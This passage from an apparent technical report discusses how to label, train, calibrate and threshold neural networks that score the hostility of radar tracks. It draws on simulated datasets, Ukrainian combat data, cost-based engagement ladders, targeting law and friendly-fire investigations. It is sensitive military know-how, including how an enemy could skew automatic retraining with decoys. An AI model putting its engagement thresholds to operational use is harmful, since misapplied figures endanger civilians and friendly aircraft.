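Boat B takes more work to label. If divers find explosives in the wreck, the analysts can estimate when it would have struck. If it was three kilometres from the tanker and moving at 15 metres a second when it sank, it would have arrived 200 seconds later, so a label of 1 is reasonable from about 10:29. If the divers find nothing, the analysts may put the chance that it was attacking at, say, 60%.

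Analysts can give the network that 0.6 as the label. Supervised training doesn't require labels to be 0 or 1, although Biswas and Nene allow only those values "because the network will undergo supervised training". Their training program measures the squared difference between output and label, which is smallest for a label of 0.6 when the output is also 0.6. Analysts can also keep the 0 or 1 and give a doubtful record less weight. Either way, they have to write down how sure they were and why, or nobody can revisit the label when new evidence turns up.

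### Intent, timing and destroyed objects

The label for a boat that hit a tanker depends on why it hit. A jammed rudder can produce the same track as an attack, and in peacetime most collisions are accidents. Analysts who infer intent from the collision alone would teach the network to classify out-of-control boats as hostile.

The analysts would make the opposite mistake by labelling boat C 0 if its crew came to attack and lost their nerve. The 0 is correct for a score that predicts acts within ten minutes, but boat C may deserve a 1 under Biswas and Nene's 2014 definition, which concerns conflicting interests. The analysts can't tell from its track and would need an intercepted message or a confession. Without one, knowing how the morning ended is likely to sway them. Once they know that boat A attacked, boat C looks like its partner, and boat A's slow pass by the tanker at 10:05 looks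 like reconnaissance. To check for this bias, they can give the tracks up to 10:30 to a colleague who doesn't know the ending. If the colleague can't pick out boat A, its early movements are weak evidence.

Labeling an attacker hostile from its first appearance, in the hope of an earlier warning, can raise the scores of harmless boats without helping anyone find the attacker. Suppose boat A spent its first half hour among the five fishing boats and moved just as they did. One sixth of the records of such movement would then be labeled 1, and the network would fit them best by giving all six boats a score of about 0.17.

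Destroyed objects cause a bias that is harder to remove, because crews shoot at whatever looks most hostile. Suppose 15 drones fly fast and low at an air base in one year. The crews shoot down ten, and the other five prove harmless. Six of the ten were attackers, but nobody knows which six. The true share of attackers is 6/15, or 0.4. If the analysts label all ten hostile, the network learns a share of 10/15, or 0.67. If they discard all ten as unknown, it learns that drones flying fast and low are never hostile. Labeling each of the ten 0.6 would give the correct share, but somebody would have to work out that figure from wreckage, survivors or intelligence.

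### What attack records leave out

Biswas and Nene illustrate their training data with small tables of invented numbers. One log has four scenes and the other has three, with three objects in each scene. Of the 21 labels, 8 are 1 and 13 are 0. Readers can't follow the labels along a track because the coordinates jump too much. Between the second and third scenes of the first log, object 1 moves about 800 units on a grid roughly 1,000 units wide. Either a long time passes between scenes, or "object 1" is a different vessel each time.

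Both logs come from attacks, and every scene contains at least one hostile object, so a network trained on them gets no examples where the right answer is all zeros. Because it processes all the objects together, it can learn that one of them is always an attacker. When there is no attack, it may then flag whichever ferry looks most like an attacker. Even a network that had learned nothing useful about position would do best by giving every object a score of 8/21, or about 0.38.

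Attacks that were called off are also missing from the data. Suppose aircraft fly straight at an air base 200 times in a year. They attack in 20 cases and turn away in the other 180, perhaps because they were only sent to test the defenders' reaction. The right score for such an approach is 0.1. If the analysts collect only the 20 attacks, every such approach in the training data ends in an attack.

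The training data also needs to include innocent objects that behave oddly. For example, a pilot boat heads straight for a tanker and comes alongside to put a harbour pilot on board. If the only boats that do this in the training data are attackers, the network has no examples from which to learn to give the pilot boat a low score.

Ordinary traffic is easy to add, because a radar that makes one record every ten seconds makes more than three million in a year. If no attack took place in that time, the ten-minute definition makes every label 0, and nobody has to judge intent. Analysts should sample different seasons, nights and storms, and search the crew's logbook for warnings and false alarms, where the unusual cases are. The proportion of attackers in the collection will still be far too high, so the designers have to correct the scores for the real base rate.

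Real attackers remain scarce, and more records of the same attack are a poor substitute for more attacks. Suppose a harbour has suffered 20 attacks, all from the east, and each was recorded every ten seconds for an hour. That makes 7,200 records of attackers but only 20 choices of direction. Even if one attack in seven came from the west, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none from the west in 20 independent attacks. If one group carried out all 20 with the same type of boat, they are even weaker evidence of how the next group would attack. Biswas and Nene used a single simulated dataset of 494 scenes and don't say how many attacks it contains.

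### Simulated attacks

A simulator can generate a thousand attacks from the west within a day, along with any number of approaches that turn back. The designer knows which objects are attackers because the program assigns them that role. But a network trained on this data learns the designer's assumptions about how attacks unfold.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) uses simulated data because combat data are secret and experiments are impractical. The simulation produced 500 flights of 20 seconds each for eight types of aircraft and missile, and each second was labelled by rules that don't depend on the intentions of anyone on board. An object is "attacking" if it points at the observer's own aircraft and is closing on it. A fighter that does this is labelled hostile, an airliner that does it is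 labelled suspicious, and an airliner that doesn't is labelled non-hostile.

Bhutia and colleagues' program assigned the right label 93% of the time, but this figure measures how well it recovered a rule they had written themselves. The program's inputs include the share of each second during which the object met the rules for attacking, and the rest of the label follows from the object's type, which the program has to estimate. Because the flights were simulated, they can't be used to test whether objects that fit the rule go on to attack.

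The speed limits Bhutia and colleagues set for the simulated flights are also strange. Their airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres a second, which is realistic near a runway, but a real jet airliner cruises at about 240. Their civilian helicopters can reach 200 metres a second, nearly twice the airliners' top speed. Of the eight simulated types, only the air-to-air missile, the fighter and the military helicopter can fly at a real airliner's cruising speed. The bombers have the same speed range as the airliners, and the program often confused the two. Bhutia and colleagues attribute this to similar flight characteristics and radar reflections, but their own settings created part of that similarity.

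An earlier simulated collection has no harmless aircraft. *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (Teng, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses 10,000 samples of enemy drones from a combat simulator. Each sample covers 12 successive moments and has one of seven labels, such as attack, retreat or surveillance. A computer assigned the labels by rule, and experts corrected the ambiguous ones. Attacks make up 18% of the samples, and feints (pretended attacks) make up 18.15%.

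Teng and colleagues' best network recognised about 91% of the attacks, but about 18% of the samples it classified as attacks were something else. It sometimes mistook feints for attacks and attacks for feints, and they attribute this to the similarity between the two. Real feints are even harder to label, because an enemy who turns away may have been pretending from the start or may have changed plans. The equal shares of feints and attacks also come from the simulation, and a network trained on them would classify real tracks as if the enemy feinted as often as it attacked.

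Researchers can't easily tell which of these methods works best. According to Bhutia and colleagues, studies of military intent each use their own simulated data, with different measurements and labels, and no public benchmark exists. Some researchers also train a second network to produce more examples from the ones they have, as in *IH-TCGAN*, a 2023 method for synthesising labelled data on the intentions of air targets. This can even out the number of examples in each class, but it can't add tactics that the original examples lack.

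### Exercises and expert labels

In an exercise, friendly crews play the attackers. Their written orders specify what they intend and when, so the labels are nearly certain, even for an attack they are ordered to break off. The radar data are real and include the usual errors, but the attackers' behaviour is less realistic. Safety rules keep them at a distance from other craft, they know that nobody will fire, and organisers often clear the area of the civil traffic that the network most needs as training examples. The volunteers in Nickerson and Matsuka's patent, whom the experimenters assigned to attack or not, took part in a small exercise of this kind, so their intentions were also known but their behaviour was also artificial.

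Experts can label real tracks whose outcome is unknown. They may recognise a manoeuvre that no rule describes, but they also disagree, and the percentage of tracks they label the same way can understate how much. Suppose two officers label the same 100 tracks and each calls eight hostile, but they agree on only four of these. Their labels match on 92 of the 100 tracks, but on only a third of the 12 tracks that at least one of them called hostile.

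Expert labels also bring back the preconceived notions that Biswas and Nene disliked in the patent, because a network trained on tracks that officers label by eye learns the officers' notions. These are harder to inspect than a formula. Experts are most useful for picking out doubtful cases and explaining the doubt, but their judgment is a poor substitute for knowing what happened.

### Civil traffic records

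Ships' broadcasts on the Automatic Identification System (AIS) provide plentiful data on ordinary movement. Researchers publish large collections of this data, such as *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026). They often use it for anomaly detection, or finding vessels that depart from the usual pattern, for instance by moving irregularly or entering a restricted area.

Anomalies are rarely labelled, and an anomaly is not the same as an attack. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) notes that no public collection of ship broadcasts labels anomalies, and that experts' labels are costly and subjective. It instead uses equations to create artificial anomalies. For a hostility score, ship broadcasts are better used as examples of harmless traffic, including traffic that looks odd. They will include a few smugglers or spies, but these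 still count as 0 if hostility is defined only as an attack within ten minutes.

A network trained on tracks from different sources may learn to distinguish the sources instead of the behaviour. Broadcast positions usually come from satellite navigation and are accurate to about ten metres, while a long-range radar may be off by 100 metres or more. If all the attackers' tracks come from radar and all the harmless ones from broadcasts, the network can separate them by how much they jitter. It would then do very well on the recorded data but flag every vessel as suspicious when all the tracks come from radar. The same can happen if all the attackers' tracks come from a simulator. The safest remedy is to take both kinds of track from the same sensors. If that isn't possible, designers can add realistic radar errors to the cleaner tracks.

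### Combat data from Ukraine

No simulator or exercise could match Ukraine's recent combat data. In March 2026, Ukraine's cabinet opened the data to companies and partner countries for training AI models. The Ministry of Defence described millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*. By August the platform, Avengers Labs, had 5 million frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of the frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle management system.

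According to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, the Dataroom has visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day, and more than 100 Ukrainian companies use it. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* that another dataset, for NATO and Ukrainian users, has taken in more than 500,000 hours of drone footage.

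Britain was the first foreign government to get access to Avengers Labs. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Britain and Ukraine signed an agreement on 24 August 2026, and that a month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Britain was also considering using the data for decision support.

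Data from past attacks is useful because war contains things nobody thinks to simulate. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* gives examples such as how drones behave under electronic jamming and how drivers try to hide or swerve. Bhutia and colleagues' slow airliners illustrate what can go wrong without real recordings.

However, these data are mostly unsuited to training a hostility score. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes material from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, not radar tracks. The categories the Ukrainian ministry lists are types of object, such as tanks, artillery, infantry, Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. A network trained on them can learn to identify an object's type. That is nearly enough to score a Shahed, which is built to fly into a target, but not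 a tank, because both armies use tanks of the same Soviet designs and none of the ministry's labels covers what a crew means to do next.

Recordings of Ukraine's wartime skies also contain few airliners or private planes, because the country closed its airspace to civil flights when the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. A network that learned from them to treat every unfamiliar aircraft as an enemy might classify aircraft accurately over the front line but poorly near an airport. A similar problem could affect a British pilot project that already uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to guard a military base against protesters and people gathering intelligence, since somebody walking along a fence in Britain is far more likely to be harmless than somebody approaching a trench.

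Recordings of past attacks can also be out of date. In June 2025 the UK government said that drone technology was advancing by one step every six weeks on average. At that rate, a recording from last year could be eight or nine steps behind. The Ukrainian ministry keeps adding new data, but releases them after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

Access rules make the labels hard to check. Developers submit their code to a secure platform, where the training takes place, and can't copy the data. This is a sensible precaution in wartime, but a developer who suspects a batch of bad labels may have to rely on the ministry to check them. The labels may, for example, miss hidden targets. A detection system trained on the Avengers data finds 70% of enemy targets in drone video. The ministry doesn't describe how its annotators work, but if they worked mainly from such a system's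 detections, the other 30% would stay unmarked, and the next network would learn to treat well-hidden vehicles as background.

### Retraining after missed attacks

Biswas and Nene let the network retrain itself whenever it fails to warn of an attack, instead of collecting every kind of attack in advance. In their simulation, a user could steer one of the dots on the radar screen through an attack, and the system then highlighted similar attacks by that user. They take this as proof that it learns. They don't report what happened when a user steered along the same route and did no harm. The network receives only positions, so it would have given the harmless run exactly the same scores if the other dots were in the same places.

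A small example shows where this leads. Suppose 100 small boats a month approach a pier from the south, and two of them attack. The network can't tell them apart, so it gives them all the same score, which starts at the correct value of 0.02. The alarm threshold is 0.5. The score is the logistic curve applied to a sum x, and a score of 0.02 corresponds to x = −3.89. After each missed attack, the program retrains on the attacker, with a label of 1, using a common rule:

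new x = old x + (label − score)

The first miss adds 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so x rises to −2.91 and the score to 0.05. Further misses continue the climb:

| Missed attacks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of every boat | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

After the fifth miss, in the third month, every boat from the south sets off the alarm, which causes 98 false alarms a month. The system no longer misses any of these attacks, so its performance is perfect by the designers' measure and the attacks no longer trigger retraining. The score therefore stays at 0.56, although the true share is still 2%.

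How fast the score rises depends on the retraining method. If the program instead adds each missed attacker to the original 100 boats and retrains on all of them, the score reaches 0.5 after 96 misses. Biswas and Nene don't specify which method they use. A program that retrains on whole scenes also includes the bystanders, labelled 0, which keeps down the scores of vessels that behave like them. But boats that approach the pier harmlessly on days without an attack still never enter the training data.

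Retraining after false alarms as well would only keep the score near the threshold. At a score of 0.56, a single harmless boat subtracts 0.56 from x and brings the score back to 0.42. Below the threshold, harmless boats no longer count as errors, so they don't lower the score any further, and the next missed attack raises it again. To return the score to 0.02, the program has to train on all the boats, including those it was right to ignore. In a typical month, two attackers then raise x by 1 − s each and 98 harmless boats lower it by s each. These changes balance when 2(1 − s) = 98s, which gives s = 0.02.

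Somebody has to find out what the highlighted boats were doing. A boat that a patrol turns back doesn't attack, even if it was going to, and a program that records this as a false alarm will give real attackers lower scores. The patrol would have to stop and search the boat, then report the result to whoever keeps the training data.

Automatic retraining also gives the enemy a way to influence the scores. In the example, five cheap boats sent along the ferry route would make every ferry set off the alarm, and the crew would probably start ignoring it. An analyst who reviews each missed attack before it enters the training data might notice the pattern. The analyst would also have time to retrain a copy of the network and have it approved while the old one stays in service.

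## Turning a score into a probability and an alarm

A score of 0.8 may look like an 80% chance of hostility only because the logistic curve always gives a number between 0 and 1. Testers have to compare scores with outcomes to find out how often objects that score 0.8 are hostile. The crew also needs to know how high the probability must be before it radios an aircraft or fires at it, which depends on how common attackers are and how bad each mistake would be.

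### Comparing scores with outcomes

Biswas and Nene report that most of their network's outputs differed from the labels by only about 0.00017, and conclude that the network gives probabilities of hostility with "sufficient certitude". Their labels were all 0 or 1, so these outputs were correct and very close to 0 or 1. The network could give equally extreme probabilities for new objects and often be wrong.

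A calibrated score matches the frequency of the outcome. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Testers can check this by grouping tracks with similar scores and counting how many in each group proved hostile. Suppose they do so for 1,000 tracks:

| Score | Tracks | Average score | Proved hostile | Share hostile |
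|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 800 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 0.95 | 70 | 0.70 |

This network is overconfident at both high and low scores. Its 100 highest-scoring tracks have an average score of 0.95, so a crew that read the scores as probabilities would expect five of those objects to be harmless, but 30 are.

The expected calibration error averages the gaps between score and share, weighted by the number of tracks in each group: 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.059. The average looks small because most tracks are harmless and have low scores, but the gap is 0.25 in the group that sets off alarms. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe a measure that uses only the largest gap.

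A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. Of the 1,000 tracks, 150 are hostile, so a program that gives every track 0.15 has no calibration error, but it gives an attacker and a ferry the same score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a weather forecast that never changes.

The Brier score, which also comes from weather forecasting, penalises both faults. It is the average of (s − y)², where s is the score and y is 1 for a hostile object and 0 for any other, so lower is better. The program that always answers 0.15 gets 0.128. If every track has its group's average score, the network in the table gets about 0.091. It would get 0.083 if its scores matched the observed shares. But when only one track in 10,000 is hostile, a program that scores everything 0 gets 0.0001 without ever raising an alarm. Testers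 can therefore learn little from a low Brier score unless they compare it with what such a program would get.

Accuracy doesn't reveal poor calibration. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compares calibrated scores with stretched and compressed versions of the same scores. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 76.9% for every version, because neither change moves any score across 0.5.

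Calibration also holds only on average, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out. Suppose the 100 tracks in the middle group all score 0.4, and 50 are fishing boats, none of them hostile, while the other 50 are speedboats, 40 of them hostile. The score is calibrated for the group, but far too high for the fishing boats and far too low for the speedboats. Testers should make a separate table for each type of object the crew is likely to meet.

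### Repairing the scores

The simplest repair, histogram binning, replaces each score with the observed share in its group, so 0.95 becomes 0.70. It needs enough hostile tracks in every group to estimate that share. Platt scaling needs less data, because it adjusts only two numbers, a and b:

q = σ(az + b)

Here z is the sum that the network passes through its final logistic curve σ, and q is the repaired score. An even simpler method, temperature scaling, leaves out b and divides z by a single number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.02 into 0.125. Whatever the temperature, 0.5 stays unchanged, so this method couldn't correct the middle row of the table, where 0.5 should become 0.4.

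Guo and colleagues tested these repairs on networks that classify images and documents. A 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.3%. A five-layer network on the same task had an error of 4.9% before scaling. Earlier research found that small networks with two possible answers were well calibrated, so Biswas and Nene's network, which has a single hidden layer, may be better calibrated than the large ones. But Guo and colleagues suggest that overconfidence grows once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, because training can then reduce the error only by pushing the outputs closer to 0 and 1. Biswas and Nene's network seems to have reached that stage, but they publish no reliability table that would show whether it is overconfident.

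All these repairs need tracks that have known outcomes and were not used in training. They also assume that future tracks will resemble those used for the repair. This assumption fails in a peacetime harbour if all the recorded tracks come from attacks.

### How rare attackers change the meaning of an alarm

Suppose a system detects 99% of hostile tracks and gives false alarms on 1% of the others, and that one track in 10,000 is hostile in peacetime. Out of a million peacetime tracks, the system correctly flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and falsely flags 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only about one in 100 of its 10,098 alarms is correct.

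During a raid, 20 tracks in 100 might be hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, the 2,000 hostile ones set off 1,980 alarms and the other 8,000 set off 80. About 96% of the alarms are now right, although the system has not changed.

False alarms can make a crew stop paying attention to alarms (the "crying wolf" effect). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research showing that a person may perform better with an alarm system than without one only when false alarms are fairly infrequent.

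A false alarm rate of "1%" is impossible to interpret unless the designers say whether it applies to tracks or to updates. The example assumes one decision per track, but a system that updates every ten seconds makes 360 decisions about a boat in an hour. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 97% of harmless boats would set off at least one in that hour. The real figure would be lower because successive scores of the same boat are usually similar.

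### Correcting the score for a new base rate

A score learned at one base rate can be converted to another with odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 0.8 has odds of 4. If b is the base rate in the training data and b′ the one in use, the corrected probability p′ follows from:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula. In Biswas and Nene's example tables, 8 of 21 labels are hostile, because every scene comes from an attack. The base-rate odds are 8/13, or 0.615. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99. Dividing 99 by 0.615 shows that a track with this score is about 161 times as common among hostile objects as among the others. Where one track in 10,000 is hostile, the base-rate odds are 1/9,999, so the corrected odds for the same score are 161/9,999 = 0.016, which is a probability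 of about 1.6%.

To reach even odds at that base rate, a track would need an original score of 0.99984, which a screen showing two decimals would display as 1.00. If Biswas and Nene's network had learned from data with the same share of hostile objects, a score 0.00017 short of 1 would correspond to about 49%. Checking that a score is right to the fourth decimal place would take far more tracks than any known collection of attacks contains. Calibration errors also carry over into the corrected probability, which is why *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that overconfident scores need to be recalibrated before the correction.

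Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tried the correction on a small neural network. They trained it on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on data in which one class made up 10%. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. On diabetes records, where one class made up 20% of the test data, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 78.3%.

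Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate an unknown base rate from new, unlabeled data. Their method corrects the new scores using the current estimate of the base rate, averages them to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. When the true share was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, which was close enough to raise accuracy to 93.6%. But their rarest class was a thousand times more common than an attacker in the peacetime example, where an estimate one percentage point too high would be about a hundred times the true value. An enemy could also raise the estimate by sending decoys, which would raise the scores of every other tracked object in the area.

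### When behaviour changes as well

The correction assumes that only the proportions of hostile and harmless objects have changed, and that each kind still behaves as it did in the training data. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that adapting is generally hard when the relationship between behaviour and hostility changes in an unknown way.

Data like Biswas and Nene's violate this assumption. The harmless objects in them are bystanders at attacks, who may be fleeing or getting out of the way, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how people behave on an ordinary day. Correcting each score separately also cannot help if the network has learned to treat some object in every scene as an attacker.

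An attack can also change how aircraft behave. Attackers may fly along an airliner route, airliners turn away from their routes, and friendly jets hurry home, some with damaged transponders. Suppose that tracks like those of the returning jets are normally 161 times as common among hostile aircraft as among non-hostile ones. If 20% of the aircraft in the area are hostile, the base-rate odds are 0.25, and the corrected probability that such a track is hostile is 98%. If a raid makes these tracks 20 times as common among non-hostile aircraft, the factor of 161 falls to 8 and the probability to 67%, but a program that updated only the base rate would still report 98%.

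### From costs to thresholds

Suppose that acting against a non-hostile object does harm H, and that failing to act against a hostile one does harm M. If the probability of hostility is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)H and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when:

p/(1 − p) > H/M

If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as letting an attacker through, the crew should fire only when p, the probability that the aircraft is hostile, exceeds 10/11, or 91%. If calling an aircraft on the radio does a hundredth of the harm of a missed attack, the crew should call whenever p exceeds 1%.

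Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. M should be the harm that acting would prevent, which is less than the whole damage of an attack. If a missile hits its target only half the time, firing prevents half the damage, so M is halved and the threshold rises from 91% to 95%. An analyst who counts a lost ship both as a cost of not firing and as a benefit of firing counts it twice and will set the threshold too low.

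Choosing the threshold that scores best on a standard accuracy measure avoids having to agree on costs, but it can lead to high costs. One such measure, the F1 score, combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases detected. In a simulation in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, the threshold with the best F1 score had the highest cost of all the rules tested.

Crews usually have more than two options. The table gives made-up costs for five of them, in units where an unopposed attack costs 1,000.

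| Action | Cost if non-hostile | Expected cost if hostile | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 1,000 | Below 1% |
| Query by radio | 1 | 900 | 1% to 4% |
| Warn | 5 | 800 | 4% to 9% |
| Inspect visually | 25 | 600 | 9% to 95% |
| Engage | 10,000 | 100 | Above 95% |

The limits come from the differences between neighbouring rows. Engaging instead of inspecting adds 9,975 to the loss if the object is harmless and subtracts 500 if it is hostile, so the odds that it is hostile must exceed 9,975/500 ≈ 20 to justify engaging, a probability of about 95%. If there is no time for a visual inspection, the crew must choose between warning and engaging. The same calculation then gives 93%, so losing the option to inspect doesn't justify firing on much weaker evidence.

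The track with a corrected probability of 1.6% warrants a radio query. If attackers fail to answer three times as often as others, silence triples the odds and raises the probability to 4.6%, so the crew sends a warning. If ignoring a warning is four times as common among attackers, the probability reaches 16%, and a fighter goes to look. To justify engaging, the pilot would have to see something about 100 times more common among attackers than among others. Each step before engagement gives the crew evidence for deciding whether to take the next. But a broken radio would explain both silences, so the second should raise the odds by less than a factor of four.

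Ralston (1999), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, applied similar reasoning to identity labels in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*. He used five labels, from "hostile" to "friend", and four hypothetical sources of evidence, including IFF and visual observation. His thresholds apply to the strength of the evidence, measured by how many times more likely the combined readings are for a hostile aircraft than for a friendly one. The costs and the ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft determine the thresholds, and sensor performance determines how often the evidence exceeds them.

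When 90% of aircraft were friendly, Ralston's evidence had to favour "hostile" by a factor of 81 before that label had the lowest expected loss. The system labelled 13% of hostile aircraft and 0.06% of friendly ones as hostile. When 99% were friendly, the required factor rose to 891, but the evidence could reach only 270 even if all four sources pointed to an enemy, so the best policy was never to declare an aircraft hostile. Ralston counted neutral aircraft as friendly, so a high proportion of airliners has the same effect.

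Designers can account for the base rate either in the threshold, as his method does, or in the score, as the correction formula does. If they do both, they count it twice.

### The base rate during an attack

When an attack begins, hostile tracks become much more common, and a system still set to a base rate of one in 10,000 will dismiss nearly all of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) argues similarly that a diagnostic program's results should reflect the higher frequency of a disease during an outbreak. In the ladder above, raising the base rate to 20% moves the track with a score of 0.99 from "query" straight to "engage", provided that the tracks' behaviour hasn't changed.

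But a higher base rate also raises the estimated probability that the friendly and civil aircraft still in the area are hostile. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024. The danger of friendly fire is greatest for aircraft that return from the fight by the same route as the enemy.

The ladder's costs can be used to work out how far the base rate should rise. The table compares two assumed base rates for a raid with 20 hostile and 80 other aircraft, in which the crew inspects every aircraft it doesn't engage. The error rates are invented.

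| Assumed base rate | Attackers engaged | Others engaged, on average | Net saving compared with inspecting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 12 of 20 | 0.4 of 80 | 2,010 |
| 50% (too high) | 16 of 20 | 0.8 of 80 | 20 |

At the correct base rate, engaging 12 attackers saves 12 × 500 = 6,000, and the expected harm to the others is 0.4 × 9,975 = 3,990. If the crew assumes a base rate of 50%, it stops four more attackers but doubles the expected harm to the others, which cancels almost the whole net benefit. If the warning was false and all 100 aircraft are harmless, the crew would shoot down an average of one aircraft with the higher setting and 0.5 with the lower. Raising the base rate is right if the new figure is accurate, but an exaggerated figure can be about as bad as leaving the crew without permission to fire.

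The hostile share should also be estimated separately for each area. A raid from the north may raise it to 20% in the northern sector and leave it at almost zero on the airliner route to the south. Using a single figure for both would endanger the airliners without catching more raiders.

Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, which avoids estimating the base rate by setting the threshold for the least favourable one. In the example, this gives the same threshold as assuming a base rate of 50%, so the crew would engage about 1% of harmless aircraft in both peace and war. That rate may be tolerable for radio queries but not for missiles.

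Better evidence is a more promising solution. Ralston added three more hypothetical sources of evidence, including the aircraft's point of origin and whether it followed the airspace rules. With half of the hostile aircraft still declared hostile, the share of friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%. This improvement depends on his assumption that errors in the new sources are independent of errors in the old ones.

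### Who may set the numbers

Ralston lets commanders judge how serious each kind of error would be, and takes the ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft from pre-battle intelligence. This division makes sense because the ratio is an estimate that can be wrong, while the seriousness of an error depends on what the commander is willing to risk. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, likewise says that the field commander controls identification tools and sets the rules of engagement to suit the situation. According to Farrell, those rules determine how confident a crew must be of a target's identity before engaging it.

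In the ALFA border system, Van den Broek and colleagues tie the constant amount of "non-suspect" evidence to the alert level, so a higher alert makes every object look more suspicious. An operator who also lowers the threshold for action only because attackers seem more likely counts the alert twice.

Crews assume a base rate even without a computer, though nobody may have written it down. The U.S. Naval Institute's *friend or foe* (1989) describes a long-standing practice in which an aircraft that failed to prove it was friendly would almost certainly be treated as hostile and engaged. This is reasonable only where few harmless aircraft fail the test. Training can also teach the wrong base rate. Shukla (2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who considered the simulated air battles unrealistic, with so much going on that they only trained crews to react. A crew that practises mostly against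 large numbers of enemy aircraft may expect the same when there are few.

The law limits what the formula for weighing errors can justify. If a commander considers a missed attack ten times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft, the formula sets the threshold for firing at a 9% probability that the target is hostile, and up to 91% of the targets at that level would be harmless. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and a similar presumption protects objects normally used for civilian purposes. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that some doubt is nevertheless acceptable in practice. They decline to name a fixed percentage and leave the judgment to a reasonable commander. They use formulas to show how the considerations interact, but warn against using them to make the decision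 mechanically.

Commanders could therefore set a minimum probability for engaging that applies however the possible errors are weighted. But changing the base rate from one in 10,000 to 20% could still move a track from meriting a radio call to exceeding the 95% minimum. Changing the base rate should require the same authority as changing the rules of engagement, and each change should apply to a stated area and expire at a stated time.

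## How non-hostile objects are taken for hostile ones

Even a carefully set threshold can't protect an airliner that has been given the wrong score. The best evidence of how such errors happen comes from official investigations into military shootdowns of friendly or civil aircraft. Crews and older automation with fixed rules made these errors, not neural networks. But a network would get its data from the same kinds of radar, data link and IFF equipment, so some of the same causes would remain. It would remove others and make a few worse. Most of the shootdowns had several causes, and investigators could seldom say how much each one contributed.

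### Missing or stale identity data

In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook several F/A-18 Super Hornets for missiles and fired at two of them. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and the jets were returning to the carrier at night. American aircraft had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reports that the crew had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

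The Navy published its findings a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of intermittent faults in the ship's IFF equipment. Some replies on the screen were out of date, replies in the secure Mode 5 failed to appear, and others didn't match the tracks that the ships shared. Link 16, the data link on which friendly aircraft report their positions, had also failed repeatedly, once for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had problems with its radar.

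The jets therefore showed up as "unknown". That label was correct, but the sailors on watch didn't know that the IFF was faulty, and they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They wrongly concluded that an unknown object flying towards the ships was almost certainly a missile.

In the earlier example with 200 friendly and two enemy aircraft, one friendly aircraft in fifty has a broken transponder, so a silent aircraft has a 33% chance of being an enemy. That figure assumes that the ship's own equipment works. If it doesn't, every aircraft seems silent.

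| Chance that the ship's IFF has failed | Chance that a friendly aircraft seems silent | Chance that a silent aircraft is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 10% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
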